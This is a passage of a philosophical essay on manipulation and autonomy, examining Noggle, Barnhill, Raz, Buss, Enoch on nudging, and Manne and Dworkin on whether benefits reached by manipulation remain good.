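The objective standard therefore seems better for deciding whether the donor has a complaint, and the influencer's standard better for judging the fundraiser. Noggle himself suggested a similar division in 2018, with the influencer's standard for personal ethics and an objective one for public policy. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulation". This drawback is perhaps tolerable, since people already distinguish between the damage a driver did and how much he was to blame for it.

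### When the faulty feeling serves the target

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it counts too much as manipulation. In one of her cases, an adviser tells a president that approving a war will get him re-elected, and the president approves it for that reason. The adviser knows the president's motives are much too selfish, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. She contrasts this with Janice's father, who made Janice feel so guilty that she gave too little weight to what she wanted.

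Barnhill first considers saying that manipulation makes people act against their own interests. The nurse is a counterexample, because she manipulated the patient even though the medicine was good for him. Barnhill instead requires that the target fall short in a way that is either "typically not in her self-interest" or likely to be bad for her in the present context.

The word "typically" keeps the nurse on the list, because people who give in to flirtation generally end up serving someone else's interests, even though this patient benefited. The donor is an easier case because people usually lose something by feeling excessive guilt about strangers, and she lost the money she donated.

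Benevolent manipulation is a borderline case when the manipulator makes someone too concerned for his own welfare. Suppose a daughter shows her father pictures of diseased lungs until he is twice as frightened of smoking as she thinks he should be. If too much fear for one's health generally does people good, by making them give up cigarettes and see a doctor, then she didn't manipulate him. If it generally makes them miserable and easy for quacks to exploit, then she did. It is strange that whether she manipulated her father should depend on how such fears affect people in general.

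Whether the fear is a kind that is usually bad for people also depends on how one describes it. Irving gave Tonya a groundless anxiety about losing her friends, which is usually bad for people, but it was also a groundless anxiety that kept her away from a violent partner, which is usually good for them.

The president's case may have a simpler explanation. The adviser told him something relevant to what he already wanted, and the selfishness was the president's own. If that is why the adviser seems innocent, the definition doesn't need a clause about self-interest, and the daughter manipulated her father by frightening him more than she thought was justified.

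Barnhill also excludes plain lying from manipulation, while Noggle includes it. On Barnhill's view, Irving and the teacher might have merely lied, but that doesn't seem to make what they did easier to justify.

### Nagging and other pressure

Suppose a woman nags her husband to stop smoking. He knows the risks and she never exaggerates them, but she raises the subject at breakfast, sighs whenever he reaches for his coat and asks him every night how many he has had. After four months he stops, mainly to get some peace. This looks like manipulation to many people, but it is hard to find a false belief or an unjustified feeling that she has given him. She may have made her wishes especially prominent in his mind, as Hansel did by sulking, but his health justifies that prominence much better than Hansel's dinner did.

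Some philosophers therefore characterise manipulation by the amount of pressure it involves, placing it between persuasion, which involves none, and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, though it would be awkward. The drug is medically necessary, so one of the first philosophical accounts of manipulation used a case in which giving in benefited the target.

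Joel Feinberg likewise describes a spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. A good aim doesn't change where an act falls on this spectrum. The wife's sighs put the same pressure on her husband whether she wants him to quit smoking or stop seeing his friends.

Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. But pressure short of coercion also includes ordinary bargains. If the wife promised to pay for a holiday once her husband had gone three months without a cigarette, she would be putting some pressure on him to stop without manipulating him. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the person applying it targets a weakness that they think will leave the other person unable to resist. On this view, the nagging would be manipulative if the wife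 were relying on her husband's inability to bear disapproval.

### Inducing mistakes

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use the same word for both. Noggle offers an explanation in his 2025 book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks a manipulator always influences the target by getting her to make a mistake. Trickery gets her to adopt a faulty belief, feeling or other mental state, while pressure gets her to make a weak-willed choice against her own judgment about what it would be best to do, which philosophers call akrasia.

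On Noggle's account, whether the nagging is manipulative depends on what the husband thinks. Suppose he believes smoking is worth the risk and that he ought to sit out the nagging, but one evening he gives in and throws his cigarettes away. He has acted against his own judgment, so his wife manipulated him. But suppose he decides a quiet home matters more to him than cigarettes. Then he has made no mistake, so on this account she did not manipulate him, even though she did exactly the same things.

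Or he may have believed for years that he ought to stop and never managed it. In that case, his wife got him to act on his own judgment, and she helped him overcome his weakness of will rather than exploiting it. He might be glad of the extra push, much as people pay a trainer to shout at them, so it isn't clear that he made a mistake by stopping for quiet rather than for his lungs.

Shlomo Cohen is a critic of the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in connection with doubts about whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. The husband who decides that he values quiet more than smoking makes that doubt serious. Noggle can say that this husband was only responding to an incentive, but then much of the nagging that pressure accounts were meant to cover would not be manipulation.

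Tonya's case raises a different problem, since she ends up doing what she has most reason to do. Noggle can reply that believing the story about her friends was still a mistake, just as a student whose two errors in a sum cancel out has still made two errors. The same is true if Irving nags her instead. Suppose she has wrongly come to think that going back would be best, but she gives in to the nagging and stays away. She makes a mistake by acting against her judgment, even though she is safer for it.

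It is harder to explain why such a mistake is bad. On Noggle's 2025 account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. A mistake can be bad for the person who makes it, as when someone misreads a timetable and misses a funeral, but Tonya's mistake kept her safe. A mistake can also be bad as a piece of thinking, whatever its consequences. Tonya's mistake was bad in this way, but so is mixing up two capital cities, and this kind of badness seems too slight to explain what is wrong with deceiving a frightened woman about her friends. Cohen, who denies that manipulation is even typically bad, questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why the wrongful cases are bad.

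Noggle's 1996 explanation does better here. If Irving disrespects Tonya by trying to mislead her, he does so however well it turns out. But then the objection is to his disrespect, and her mistake matters mainly because he set out to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation. Tonya might feel foolish if she found out that she had misjudged her friends by herself. If she learned that Irving had planted the idea, she could reasonably be angry with him, even if also grateful, though her mistake would be the same.

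## Raz's claim that manipulation violates autonomy as much as coercion

One explanation of that anger is that Irving took over a decision that was Tonya's to make. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, gave an influential account of why this matters in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, who shapes it through her own decisions. He holds that manipulating people violates their autonomy as much as coercing them does. If he is right, a benevolent manipulator does little to defend himself by pointing out that he never forced anyone.

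### What autonomy requires

Raz uses "autonomy" both for an achievement, a life that someone has shaped for herself, and for the capacity to shape one. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz values the capacity only because he values its use. A person has the capacity if she has the mental abilities to reason, plan and understand herself to some degree, has an adequate range of options, and is independent. Independence, which Raz describes rather briefly, amounts to freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people.

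Raz illustrates the need for options with a man in a pit, who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman, who can think of nothing but staying alive. Neither is autonomous. An adequate range of options includes lasting choices, such as friends and careers, as well as small ones, such as when to comb one's hair.

Independence is different because it concerns how other people treat someone. Suppose Tonya plans to drive back to her partner one evening. She is stuck whether snow closes the road or Irving lets down her tyres, but only in the second case has anyone interfered with her independence. This is why Raz calls autonomy partly a social ideal, and why he thinks a person can lack independence even if she has a sound mind and plenty of options.

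Coercion usually makes a person's options worse. In one of Raz's examples, someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys. The pianist may be thinking clearly, and obeying is probably sensible, but Raz considers his options inadequate because refusing would end the life he has, even if he could later live well without playing the piano. Manipulation, according to Raz, leaves a person's options unchanged but distorts how she makes decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. After Irving lies to Tonya about her friends, she can go back to her partner as easily as before, but she is now deciding on the basis of something Irving made up.

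Raz nevertheless thinks that coercion and manipulation do the same thing to independence. In a passage quoted by Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong’s Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, he says that both "subject the will of one person to that of another". His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person is fully autonomous only if nobody else subjects her will to his own.
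2. Someone who coerces her does this by changing what she can choose.
3. Someone who manipulates her does it by changing how she chooses.
4. The subjection is what violates her autonomy, and the method makes no difference.
5. So manipulation violates her autonomy as much as coercion does.

The claim that the method makes no difference is the easiest to doubt. Manipulation and coercion could both violate autonomy without violating it equally, just as a burglar and a pickpocket both steal but don't necessarily steal the same amount.

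### Comparing a threat with a lie

The threat takes away the pianist's options and his independence, both of which Raz thinks autonomy requires. A manipulator seems to take away only independence, unless he goes on long enough to damage the target's mental abilities, as gaslighting can. This suggests coercion is worse, but as Burra points out, the loss of options plays only a secondary role in Raz's theory. Some coercion removes options so trivial that nobody needs them to be autonomous, yet it can still be an insult because it treats the person as someone who does not run her own life.

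Coercion and manipulation are easier to compare when the stakes are similar. Suppose Irving knows that Tonya has hidden some income from the tax office and threatens to report her if she goes back to her partner. She stays away. In the original case she also stays away, but because he has lied to her about her friends.

If Irving threatens Tonya, she knows why she is staying and who is responsible. She can resent him, ask a lawyer how much trouble she is really in, or wait until he moves to another city. Her opinions of her partner and her friends are still her own. If Irving lies to her instead, she can do nothing about his interference because she doesn't know about it. She may also stop confiding in her friends, and the damage will last as long as she believes him. In these respects the lie damages her autonomy more than the threat does.

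On the other hand, the threat really would make going back to her partner more expensive, because she might have to pay a large fine. If she went back after the lie, she would discover that her friends still wanted to see her.

This difference disappears if Irving is bluffing and would never report her. Then nothing would happen to her if she went back, just as nothing would happen to her friendships in the original case. He has changed only what she believes would happen. Most people would probably still say he coerced her, because she gave in to a threat. It is hard to believe that this false threat violates her autonomy far more than an equally frightening false warning. The bluff therefore gives some support to Raz's view that the method doesn't matter.

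Mild pressure is a better counterexample to Raz's claim. The woman who nags her husband to stop smoking does so openly, so he can resent her, argue with her or go for a walk. He also loses much less than he would if she threatened to take their children away. The nurse who flirts with her patient puts even less pressure on him. Raz's claim is false if "as much as" means that every instance of manipulation is as bad for autonomy as typical coercion.

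A defender of Raz could answer that coercion can be mild too. A small fine for not wearing a seatbelt barely violates anyone's autonomy, while tricking someone into a marriage seriously violates theirs. On this view, how much an influence violates autonomy depends on how important the decision is, how hard the influence is to resist and how long its effects last. Whether the influence is coercion or manipulation doesn't matter in itself. This claim is weaker than Raz's but more plausible, and it still implies that manipulating someone isn't excused by the fact that they weren't forced.

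### Why object to being steered toward the good?

Another part of Raz's theory seems to help the benevolent manipulator. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. For example, freely choosing to be cruel to animals has no value, and a person who can't make that choice loses nothing that matters morally.

In *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz combines perfectionism, here the view that governments may promote good ways of life, with the harm principle, which says that the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. He thinks the two are compatible because the perfectionism he recommends does not rely on coercion.

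But suppose that friendship really is good for the recluse whose neighbour lured him to a dinner party with a story about a broken tap, and that another evening alone would have done him no good. On Raz's view, his free choice to stay at home would have had no value as an exercise of autonomy, so it is unclear what the neighbour took from him. Tonya's case is even harder, because returning to an abusive partner is clearly a bad option. If autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, it is not obvious what she loses when Irving steers her away from going back.

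Raz gives a practical reason against using coercion in this way. According to the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, whose reconstruction appears in Colburn (2012), *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, states cannot in practice coerce people out of bad choices without also getting in the way of good ones. Prison, for example, keeps a man from his family as well as from gambling. Quong replies that well-aimed coercion might block only the bad choice, in which case the argument would not apply. This reply is especially troublesome for extending Raz's reason to manipulation, because manipulators can often aim very precisely, as when the story about the tap deprived the recluse of just one evening alone.

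#### Independence and disrespect

A better answer is that the target's complaint doesn't depend on the value of what she would have chosen. If a man secretly opens his sister's letters, she can object even if they are only advertisements. Independence depends partly on how people treat each other, so the recluse can object to his neighbour's trick without showing that his evening alone would have been worth much.

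One could still ask why independence matters when a person would have put her autonomy to no good use. Raz's remarks about insult suggest an answer. Coercing someone may express contempt for her by treating her as if she were not autonomous, even if the practical consequences are small. Irving's lie may be disrespectful in a similar way, since he treats Tonya's judgment as an obstacle to get around.

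But Raz thinks an ideal liberal state committed to protecting its citizens' autonomy would not insult them by coercing them. Irving might claim the same exemption, because he too wants Tonya to be free of someone who controls her. But the state can publish its laws and explain them to the people they bind, while Irving would ruin his plan if he explained it to Tonya. In this respect it is harder to clear him of disrespect than to clear the state, although this doesn't apply to someone who nags openly.

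On Quong's account, paternalism is disrespectful because the paternalist tries to benefit someone whom he judges unable to look after her own interests in the situation, and he acts because of that judgment. In one of his examples of paternalism, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. But her offer is open, so any disrespect in it can't be what distinguishes manipulation from honest ways of helping someone. It is also unclear why a low opinion of someone's willpower is insulting when she shares it. Tonya may herself have told Irving that she was afraid of going back.

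Quong doubts that appeals to disrespect or subjection can save Raz's argument. He sees no reason to think it disrespectful to prevent someone from taking an option we can be confident is bad. And if the problem is subjecting people's wills, he thinks Raz must also give up the gentle forms of perfectionism that Raz wants to keep.

Subsidies are Quong's main example. Suppose a government taxes everyone to make opera tickets cheaper. Most citizens would rather have kept their money, and the government has deliberately changed their situation so that some will choose opera who otherwise wouldn't. Quong counts this as manipulation, using an account he borrows from Robert Nozick. If manipulation violates autonomy as much as coercion does, Raz must reject the subsidy. If he makes an exception for it, he has no principled way to rule out coercing people toward good choices.

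Billingham replies on Raz's behalf that this assumes citizens were entitled to keep the money. Raz thinks people have a duty to help give each other the conditions of autonomy, including a range of valuable options. If the tax only makes citizens fulfil this duty, the situation before the tax was not a fair baseline, and the subsidy is not manipulative. Billingham recognises that this reply works only if people would lack adequate options without the government's help.

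A simpler reply is that, on Raz's own description, manipulation distorts how people decide without interfering with their options, whereas a subsidy changes the options. Someone who goes to the opera because it is cheap has made an ordinary decision about how to spend an evening. An employer who adds money to whatever his employees save for retirement has given them a reason to save, while one who pretends that their colleagues look down on non-savers has tricked them. Raz's claim that manipulation violates autonomy as much as coercion is plausible for the second employer but not the first, so it becomes harder to believe as the definition of manipulation broadens.

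#### Responsibility for one's own life

Colburn answers Quong by appealing to responsibility. He says that a person is the author of her life only if it follows the pattern she values and she is responsible for its doing so. Her own free and intentional actions must bring this about, and it must be appropriate to hold her to account for it, for instance by praising or blaming her. Following the pattern is not enough, because that could happen by chance or through what he calls "benevolent external management".

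Colburn uses this idea to argue that coercion always damages autonomy, but it applies to manipulation too. Tonya stays away intentionally, so she is still partly responsible for it. But suppose a cousin later admires her for her courage in putting her safety first. The praise doesn't quite fit if she actually stayed away because she was afraid of losing her friends.

This explains why a life that someone else has steered is less autonomous, even if it is good. It doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because Raz still has to explain why losing autonomy matters when the person would have used it badly.

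One solution is to deny Raz's claim that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), David Enoch concludes that this claim is too strong, as is Raz's claim that bad options don't matter for the value of autonomy. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, similarly argues that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects in order to have an adequate range.

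Ordinary unwise choices support Enoch's criticism. Suppose a woman leaves a secure job to open a bookshop that is bound to fail. If her brother had tricked her into keeping the job, she would have been richer and perhaps happier. Still, there seems to be some value in her running the shop because she decided to. If so, the recluse lost something when his neighbour tricked him, even if he gained more from the dinner.

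It is harder to believe that freely returning to an abusive partner has any value. Tonya's complaint seems to depend more on how Irving treated her than on the value of the choice he prevented. This fits Enoch's other observation in the chapter, that Raz's account of autonomy is deeply relational, perhaps more than other readers have appreciated.

### Buss's case against explaining the wrong by autonomy

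Sarah Buss denies that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two arguments she gave for this in 2005.

Buss first argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. Irving's plan works only if Tonya decides to stay away, and the teacher's works only if the student signs up. Buss thinks manipulated people keep their autonomy if they still make their own choices.

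One could reply that autonomy involves being able to achieve one's aims as well as choosing them, and that false beliefs get in the way. Someone who changes the signs at a railway station doesn't affect a traveller's aims or powers of reasoning, but the traveller may end up in the wrong town. This reply works well for harmful manipulation but less well for the benevolent kind, because Irving's lie helps Tonya do what she had already decided to do. If autonomy were only the ability to achieve one's chosen aims, he would have increased hers.

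A better reply to Buss is that coercion also leaves people to choose. The pianist chooses to obey the threat, and whoever threatened him depends on that choice. If being left to choose were enough for autonomy, the threat would not violate his autonomy. It clearly does, so leaving people to choose does not show that manipulators respect their autonomy.

Buss's second argument is that autonomous people would have no good reason to reject all manipulative influence. She thinks manipulation and deception are common, often harmless and sometimes valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People courting often hide how nervous they are, pretend to be less available than they are and wait for a flattering moment to declare themselves. Few people would want a love affair in which nobody did any of this.

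A defender of the autonomy account can accept all of this and say that manipulation is not wrong when an autonomous person would consent to it. That reply would rely heavily on hypothetical consent, which has its own problems. But the argument also has a gap, because people can reasonably accept things that temporarily reduce their autonomy, as patients do when they agree to a general anaesthetic. Manipulation that an autonomous person would welcome could therefore still reduce her autonomy, and this could explain why manipulation is wrong when she would not welcome it.

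Buss is more persuasive if one reads her as saying that autonomy is only part of the explanation. Patricia Greenspan finds explanations based on autonomy and on trust compatible. She suggests that autonomy is not such a central concern in small-scale personal relationships, though it places important constraints on them. When Irving lies to his friend Tonya, he betrays her trust as well as interfering with her decision. An employer who sets a pension default has less trust to betray, so if employees have a complaint about the default, autonomy probably has to explain more of that complaint.

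### Manipulation that makes people more autonomous

The autonomy account also has difficulty with manipulation that leaves the target more autonomous than before. The teacher's student, for example, lost some independence on the day he signed up, but by Raz's standards the class improved both his mental abilities and his range of options.

*Backsliding* is different because Irving is protecting a decision Tonya has already made. He may also be protecting her independence. Abusive partners often control people through threats and lies, so if she went back, she might face far more interference from her partner than from Irving.

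One could say that because such manipulation increases autonomy, it isn't wrong, a response Noggle calls "biting the bullet". But it still seems it would have been better for Irving to find an honest way to keep Tonya from going back. If manipulation were wrong only when it reduced autonomy overall, there would be nothing to regret about what Irving did.

Noggle suggests that the autonomy account can explain this by considering different periods. Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy this evening, which is why an honest method would be better, but he increases it over the coming years, which is why the lie is not wrong on balance. The same applies to the teacher, but only if she had no honest way of getting the student into the class. She could have told him about the careers it leads to, and if she never tried that, the good the class did him is a poor excuse for manipulating him.

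This proposal will not satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of increasing it. They see autonomy as a limit on what others may do to us, not only as something to maximize. The class taught the student to think critically about his choices, so he might question his decision to take it and come to agree with them.

According to Burra, Raz does not object to coercion that reduces people's options when this is necessary to promote their autonomy, as many paternalistic measures do. If manipulation is no worse for autonomy than coercion, it should sometimes be permissible for the same reason. Suppose it would be all right for Irving to take Tonya's car keys for one night to keep her from going back. Raz's comparison gives us no reason to think a lie with the same effect would be worse. His claim therefore also gives benevolent manipulators a defence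 in some cases, although it seemed to count heavily against them.

But counting gains and losses over time does not explain what Tonya loses this evening. She still has the final say about whether to go back, and she does what she had decided when she was thinking clearly, so it is not obvious which part of her autonomy is missing.

### Enoch on what nudging takes away

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, tries to answer a question of this kind about nudges, mainly paternalistic ones. The best of them do not coerce or deceive anyone, yet he thinks they still fall short of fully respecting people's autonomy. Nudges seem problematic to him even when someone readily admits that the salad is better for her than the fries and that she is too weak-willed to choose it, so he does not think the objection to them is just resentment at others who claim to know better.

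Enoch's explanation begins with two values that people mean by "autonomy". He imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet, because he wants to stay healthy for the people he loves and the work he cares about. Then he sees a fancy dessert and gives in. Nobody forced him, but he has acted against his own deep commitments. He calls the value missing here "non-alienation", which means shaping one's life according to one's deep commitments.

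Now suppose Enoch's son, who knows about this weakness, takes the dessert away despite his father's protests. Enoch's life is then more in line with his commitments, but he no longer has the final say about what he eats. Enoch calls this second value, having the final say, "sovereignty".

A good nudge seems to leave both values intact. In another of Enoch's examples, he keeps kosher and eats every day in a cafeteria that serves bacon, which he sometimes finds hard to resist. To help him, the owner keeps the bacon away from eye level. Enoch can still take the bacon, so he has sovereignty. He doesn't take it, so he lives up to his commitment. Even so, something seems missing that would have been present if he had seen the bacon and resisted it.

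To explain what is missing, Enoch compares autonomy with archery. A skilled archer might hit the bullseye because a gust of wind blew her arrow back on course. Her achievement is incomplete because she did not hit the target through her skill. Some philosophers similarly say that knowledge requires believing the truth because one has thought well. Enoch argues that full autonomy likewise requires living by one's deep commitments because one had the final say. When the man who keeps kosher resists the bacon by himself, his choice and his commitment are enough to explain what he did. When the nudge works, a good explanation also has to include where the owner put the bacon.

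#### What counts as a good explanation

This "because" refers to the facts that a good explanation would mention, and these depend on the context. If someone asks why a house burned down, we normally mention the match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Being a cause isn't enough, since every choice has too many causes. Perhaps Enoch also resisted because a colleague was kind to him that morning, or because the room was cool.

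The owner's intention therefore matters. If he had moved the bacon to make room for a more profitable dish, the move might have affected Enoch's choice just as much. But it would usually be a background fact, like the oxygen, and Enoch thinks it would reduce his autonomy less, or not at all. Enoch notes that Raz makes a similar point about coercion, which Raz thinks affects autonomy more than an unintended loss of the same options.

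Autonomy also comes in degrees, so Enoch can say that a nudge reduces it without destroying it. If nearly everyone sticks with a pension default, the default explains most of what employees do and their sovereignty explains very little. If many opt out, the default does less damage to the autonomy of those who stay. Enoch also imagines an employer who gives her staff good reasons to save, but in a deep voice, because she has heard that people trust deep voices. Their decision is then partly a response to her reasons and partly to her voice.

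He uses a more personal example to show that the problem isn't limited to governments and employers. A man wants his partner to agree to the holiday he prefers. He knows she gives way more easily after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to bring it up. Enoch adds that she will enjoy this holiday more than the one she would have chosen, so the plan is for her good as well. The wrong is easier to see if we imagine a relationship in which almost every conversation is like this.

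Enoch thinks his objection might hold even if the partner reasons better after dinner, perhaps because hunger makes her unreasonably stubborn. This distinguishes his view from accounts that object to manipulation because it makes people think badly. An influence that improves her reasoning can still be part of why she ends up with the holiday that suits her.

#### How much this explains

The view implies that small losses of autonomy are very common. A head of department who wins over the dean with an attractive presentation slightly reduces the dean's autonomy, and a lecturer who tells jokes to keep students listening slightly reduces theirs. Enoch accepts this and says that people are often autonomous but rarely as autonomous as they could be. This is believable, but it means that a loss of autonomy can't by itself show that an influence is wrong. Enoch treats whether the influence is wrong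 as a further question.

His view is less convincing about people who nudge themselves. He says he achieves less by keeping his chocolate in the department office than he would by keeping it on his desk and eating it in moderation. That may be true of his self-control, but he decided to put the chocolate there, so his own decision seems to explain why he eats less of it. By his own test, he seems to be living by his commitments because he had the final say.

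It is also somewhat unclear which explanations count. A visitor who asks why so many employees save for retirement will want to hear about the default, but a manager who has set the same default in every office and asks why people save more in one of them will want a different explanation. It would be odd if the employees' autonomy depended on who was asking. Enoch suggests that only contexts relevant to the person and her autonomy should count, but he admits that he isn't sure exactly how to pick them out.

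Despite these problems, his account explains *Backsliding* well. Tonya is deeply committed to leaving her partner, she has the final say, and she stays away. But any explanation of why she stayed away this evening has to include Irving's story about her friends. That is why it would have been better if Irving had helped her remember her own reasons, even though the result would have been the same. Enoch thinks that manipulation often has this fault, and that nudges are one kind of manipulation.

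The account fits less well when the target does not already share the manipulator's aim. The recluse is committed to being left alone, so his neighbour both cuts the link between his sovereignty and his commitments and gets him to act against those commitments, which is a more obvious offence against his autonomy. The student may not have had any deep commitment that bore on whether to take the class. If so, signing up neither served nor went against his commitments, and one would have to object to the flattery on other grounds, such as that it misled him.

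Enoch's distinction also gives a more exact way to test Raz's comparison. The son who takes the dessert away deprives his father of the final say. The cafeteria owner leaves Enoch with the final say and helps him keep to his commitments, so the owner takes less from Enoch than the son takes from his father. If the owner's nudge is manipulation, it violates autonomy less than coercion would. But Enoch also counts misleading someone about a decision as a standard way of compromising autonomy. If the son had left the dessert on the table and falsely told his father that the cream had gone off, his father could still have eaten it, but he would have had much less of a say than Enoch has over the bacon in the cafeteria.

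## Whether something good stays good when reached by manipulation

People who defend Irving or the teacher assume that the target got something worth having. Their critics usually grant this but say the manipulation was wrong anyway. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Kate Manne instead argues that manipulating people for their own good against their will almost never does them any good, so there is usually no benefit to weigh against the wrong.

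### The willingness argument

Manne starts from what she calls the veto power view of well-being, which holds that potential goods such as love, knowledge and pleasure become good for a particular person only if she is willing to have them. Willingness isn't enough by itself, since someone could want to be miserable and gain nothing by getting her wish.

Being willing is different from having an appetite. A woman's mouth may water at walnuts she is saving for her guests, but she is still unwilling to eat them. Similarly, someone getting over a break-up or trying to finish a big project may be unwilling to fall in love at the moment, even if she knows she would enjoy it. If Amélie engineers a love affair for her, then on Manne's view the affair isn't good for her, however blissful it is, and it may keep her from finishing the project.

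Manne then applies the view to people who do want the good in question. Suppose a woman is looking for love but wants to find it on her own terms. Her friends invite her to dinner and seat her next to a single man they have picked out. She would have said no to this if they had asked. Manne thinks she can veto the method as well as the good, and the argument runs like this:

1. A potential good benefits a person only if she is willing to have it.
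2. She may be willing to have it, but not to have it come about in a certain way.
3. In that case, getting it in that way doesn't benefit her.
4. Someone who manipulates her against her will gives her something she is unwilling to have, or unwilling to have in that way.
5. So he doesn't benefit her.

The third step is the hardest to accept. Suppose the woman marries the man from the dinner party and, forty happy years later, the hostess confesses to the seating plan. The wife may be annoyed and insist that she would have stayed at home had she known. Even so, the marriage seems to have been good for her, and her friends' scheming seems to be a separate matter that she could object to.

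Manne has a partial answer for people whose wishes change. If an unwanted love affair makes someone glad to be in love, she says, the manipulator has changed what is in that person's interests rather than given her something that was in her interests at the time. This is reasonable, but it means that the affair does benefit her later, because her wishes have changed and she is now willing to have it. The answer also doesn't help with the dinner party, because that woman wanted love all along.

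Objective-list theorists will deny the first step as well. Suppose an old soldier with a broken hip refuses morphine because he thinks it is for weaklings, and a nurse slips it into his tea. His pain stops and he sleeps. He can object to being deceived, but the relief seems good for him whether or not he was willing to have it. Manne would have to disagree, because she thinks people can also embrace potential ills, and that avoiding them is then not in their interests. That sounds right about a mourner who doesn't want anyone to cheer her up, but much less plausible about the soldier.

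Ignorance is another difficulty. A patient who thinks the hospital is trying to poison him refuses the medicine that will save him. Manne could say that he is refusing what he thinks is poison, so he hasn't really vetoed the medicine. But if a refusal counts only when the person understands what she is refusing, manipulators can often claim that it doesn't count, as the neighbour could by saying that the recluse has forgotten what friendship is like.

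A milder view than Manne's would avoid some of these problems. Wilkinson, in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), names Raz among the philosophers who roughly favour the view that something contributes to a person's well-being only if she wants it or takes pleasure in it. On that view the soldier benefits if he enjoys the relief, and so does a recluse who dreaded the dinner party but enjoyed it. The milder view is easier to believe, but it implies that manipulated people receive most of the benefits that Manne says they don't.

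#### The exception for depression

Manne says that manipulating people for their own good is almost always a bad idea. She makes an exception for cases such as depression, in which a person's interests have shrunk to almost nothing. As a last resort, giving that person a new lease on life may be worth overriding the interests they still have.

The exception is humane, but it creates a problem for the rest of her view. If the depressed man isn't willing to get better, recovery isn't in his interests now, so only the interests he will have once he recovers can justify the manipulation. But the recluse might also acquire new interests if he made some friends. Manne can answer that the recluse already has plenty of interests for his neighbour to override, while the depressed man has hardly any. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. Deciding how much it matters means weighing the interests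 the manipulator overrides against the ones he creates, and the argument was supposed to make that sort of weighing unnecessary.

Hershenov (2016) recounts an example from the philosopher David Velleman that raises a related doubt. A man who has done something horrible loathes himself and no longer cares about his own good, but he can still see that certain things are in his interest. He seems to be right about this, though Manne's view implies that he is mistaken whenever he is unwilling to have them. If his sister tricks him into eating properly, the food does him good, and his objection is that he doesn't deserve it.

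#### Whether a complaint shows that there was no benefit

Manne also argues from the fact that manipulated people have a complaint. She imagines that Frank steals a pair of sapphire earrings and gives them to Jane, who loves them. Frank acted wrongly, but Jane isn't his victim. Manne thinks that if the people Amélie manipulates really benefited, they would be in Jane's position, and Amélie would have broken a general moral rule without wronging them in particular. Since she clearly did wrong them, it is more plausible that she didn't benefit them.

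But Frank stole from someone else, which is why Jane has no complaint. Suppose a patient asks her dentist to fill one tooth and leave another alone. While she is under anaesthetic, he pulls the second tooth, which was rotten and would soon have made her ill. She is better off, but she is also the person he wronged. So someone can have a complaint against a person who benefited her, and the fact that Amélie's targets have a complaint doesn't show that she gave them nothing of value.

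Manne's stronger point is that unwanted help often does harm. It can stop someone from doing what she had rightly judged to be best for her, and it can hurt, frighten or anger her if she finds out. A manipulator has to take these harms into account, but they reduce the benefit without cancelling it. The argument also doesn't apply to benefits to other people. Even if the fundraiser's donor was unwilling to give, the children fed by her donation want the food.

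### The endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the encyclopedia article on paternalism) made a similar argument in his Tanner Lecture, "Foundations of Liberal Equality". According to *How Liberal is Liberal Equality*, a comment on the lecture, he wanted to base liberal politics on an account of how to live, instead of treating it as a truce between people who set their convictions aside.

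Dworkin thinks living well means performing well, by responding skilfully to the challenge of having a life to lead. Because a performance has to be the performer's own, he accepts the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing can improve a person's life unless she accepts it as good. He gives the example of a misanthrope whom many people love but who considers love worthless. He thinks their affection does little to improve the misanthrope's life. He would presumably say the same about the recluse.

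Endorsing something is different from being willing to have it. Someone can go willingly to a party he considers a waste of an evening, or value friendship but be unwilling to see anyone tonight. Dworkin's constraint also has a narrower scope than Manne's veto. Dworkin distinguishes critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good, from volitional interests, which concern getting what she happens to want. He argues against critical paternalism, which tries to give people better lives than the ones they believe in. His argument doesn't apply to weak paternalism, such as the seatbelt rule, because it serves volitional interests.

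Dworkin requires the endorsement to be genuine. Otherwise, someone could satisfy the constraint by dragging the misanthrope into company and then hypnotising him into valuing it. An endorsement doesn't count if it comes from hypnosis, brainwashing or fear, or if the method that produced it made the person less able to judge the change for herself. Dworkin does allow brief and limited compulsion, such as making a child practise an instrument. She will probably come to agree that it was good for her, and if she doesn't, she has lost little.

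This rules out less manipulation than it may seem to. When a cult showers a recruit with affection and he values the group because he fears losing that affection, the manipulation is still producing his approval. The teacher's student, by contrast, can judge the class using the skill it gave him. If he concludes that it was worth taking, his approval doesn't depend on the flattery that came before it.

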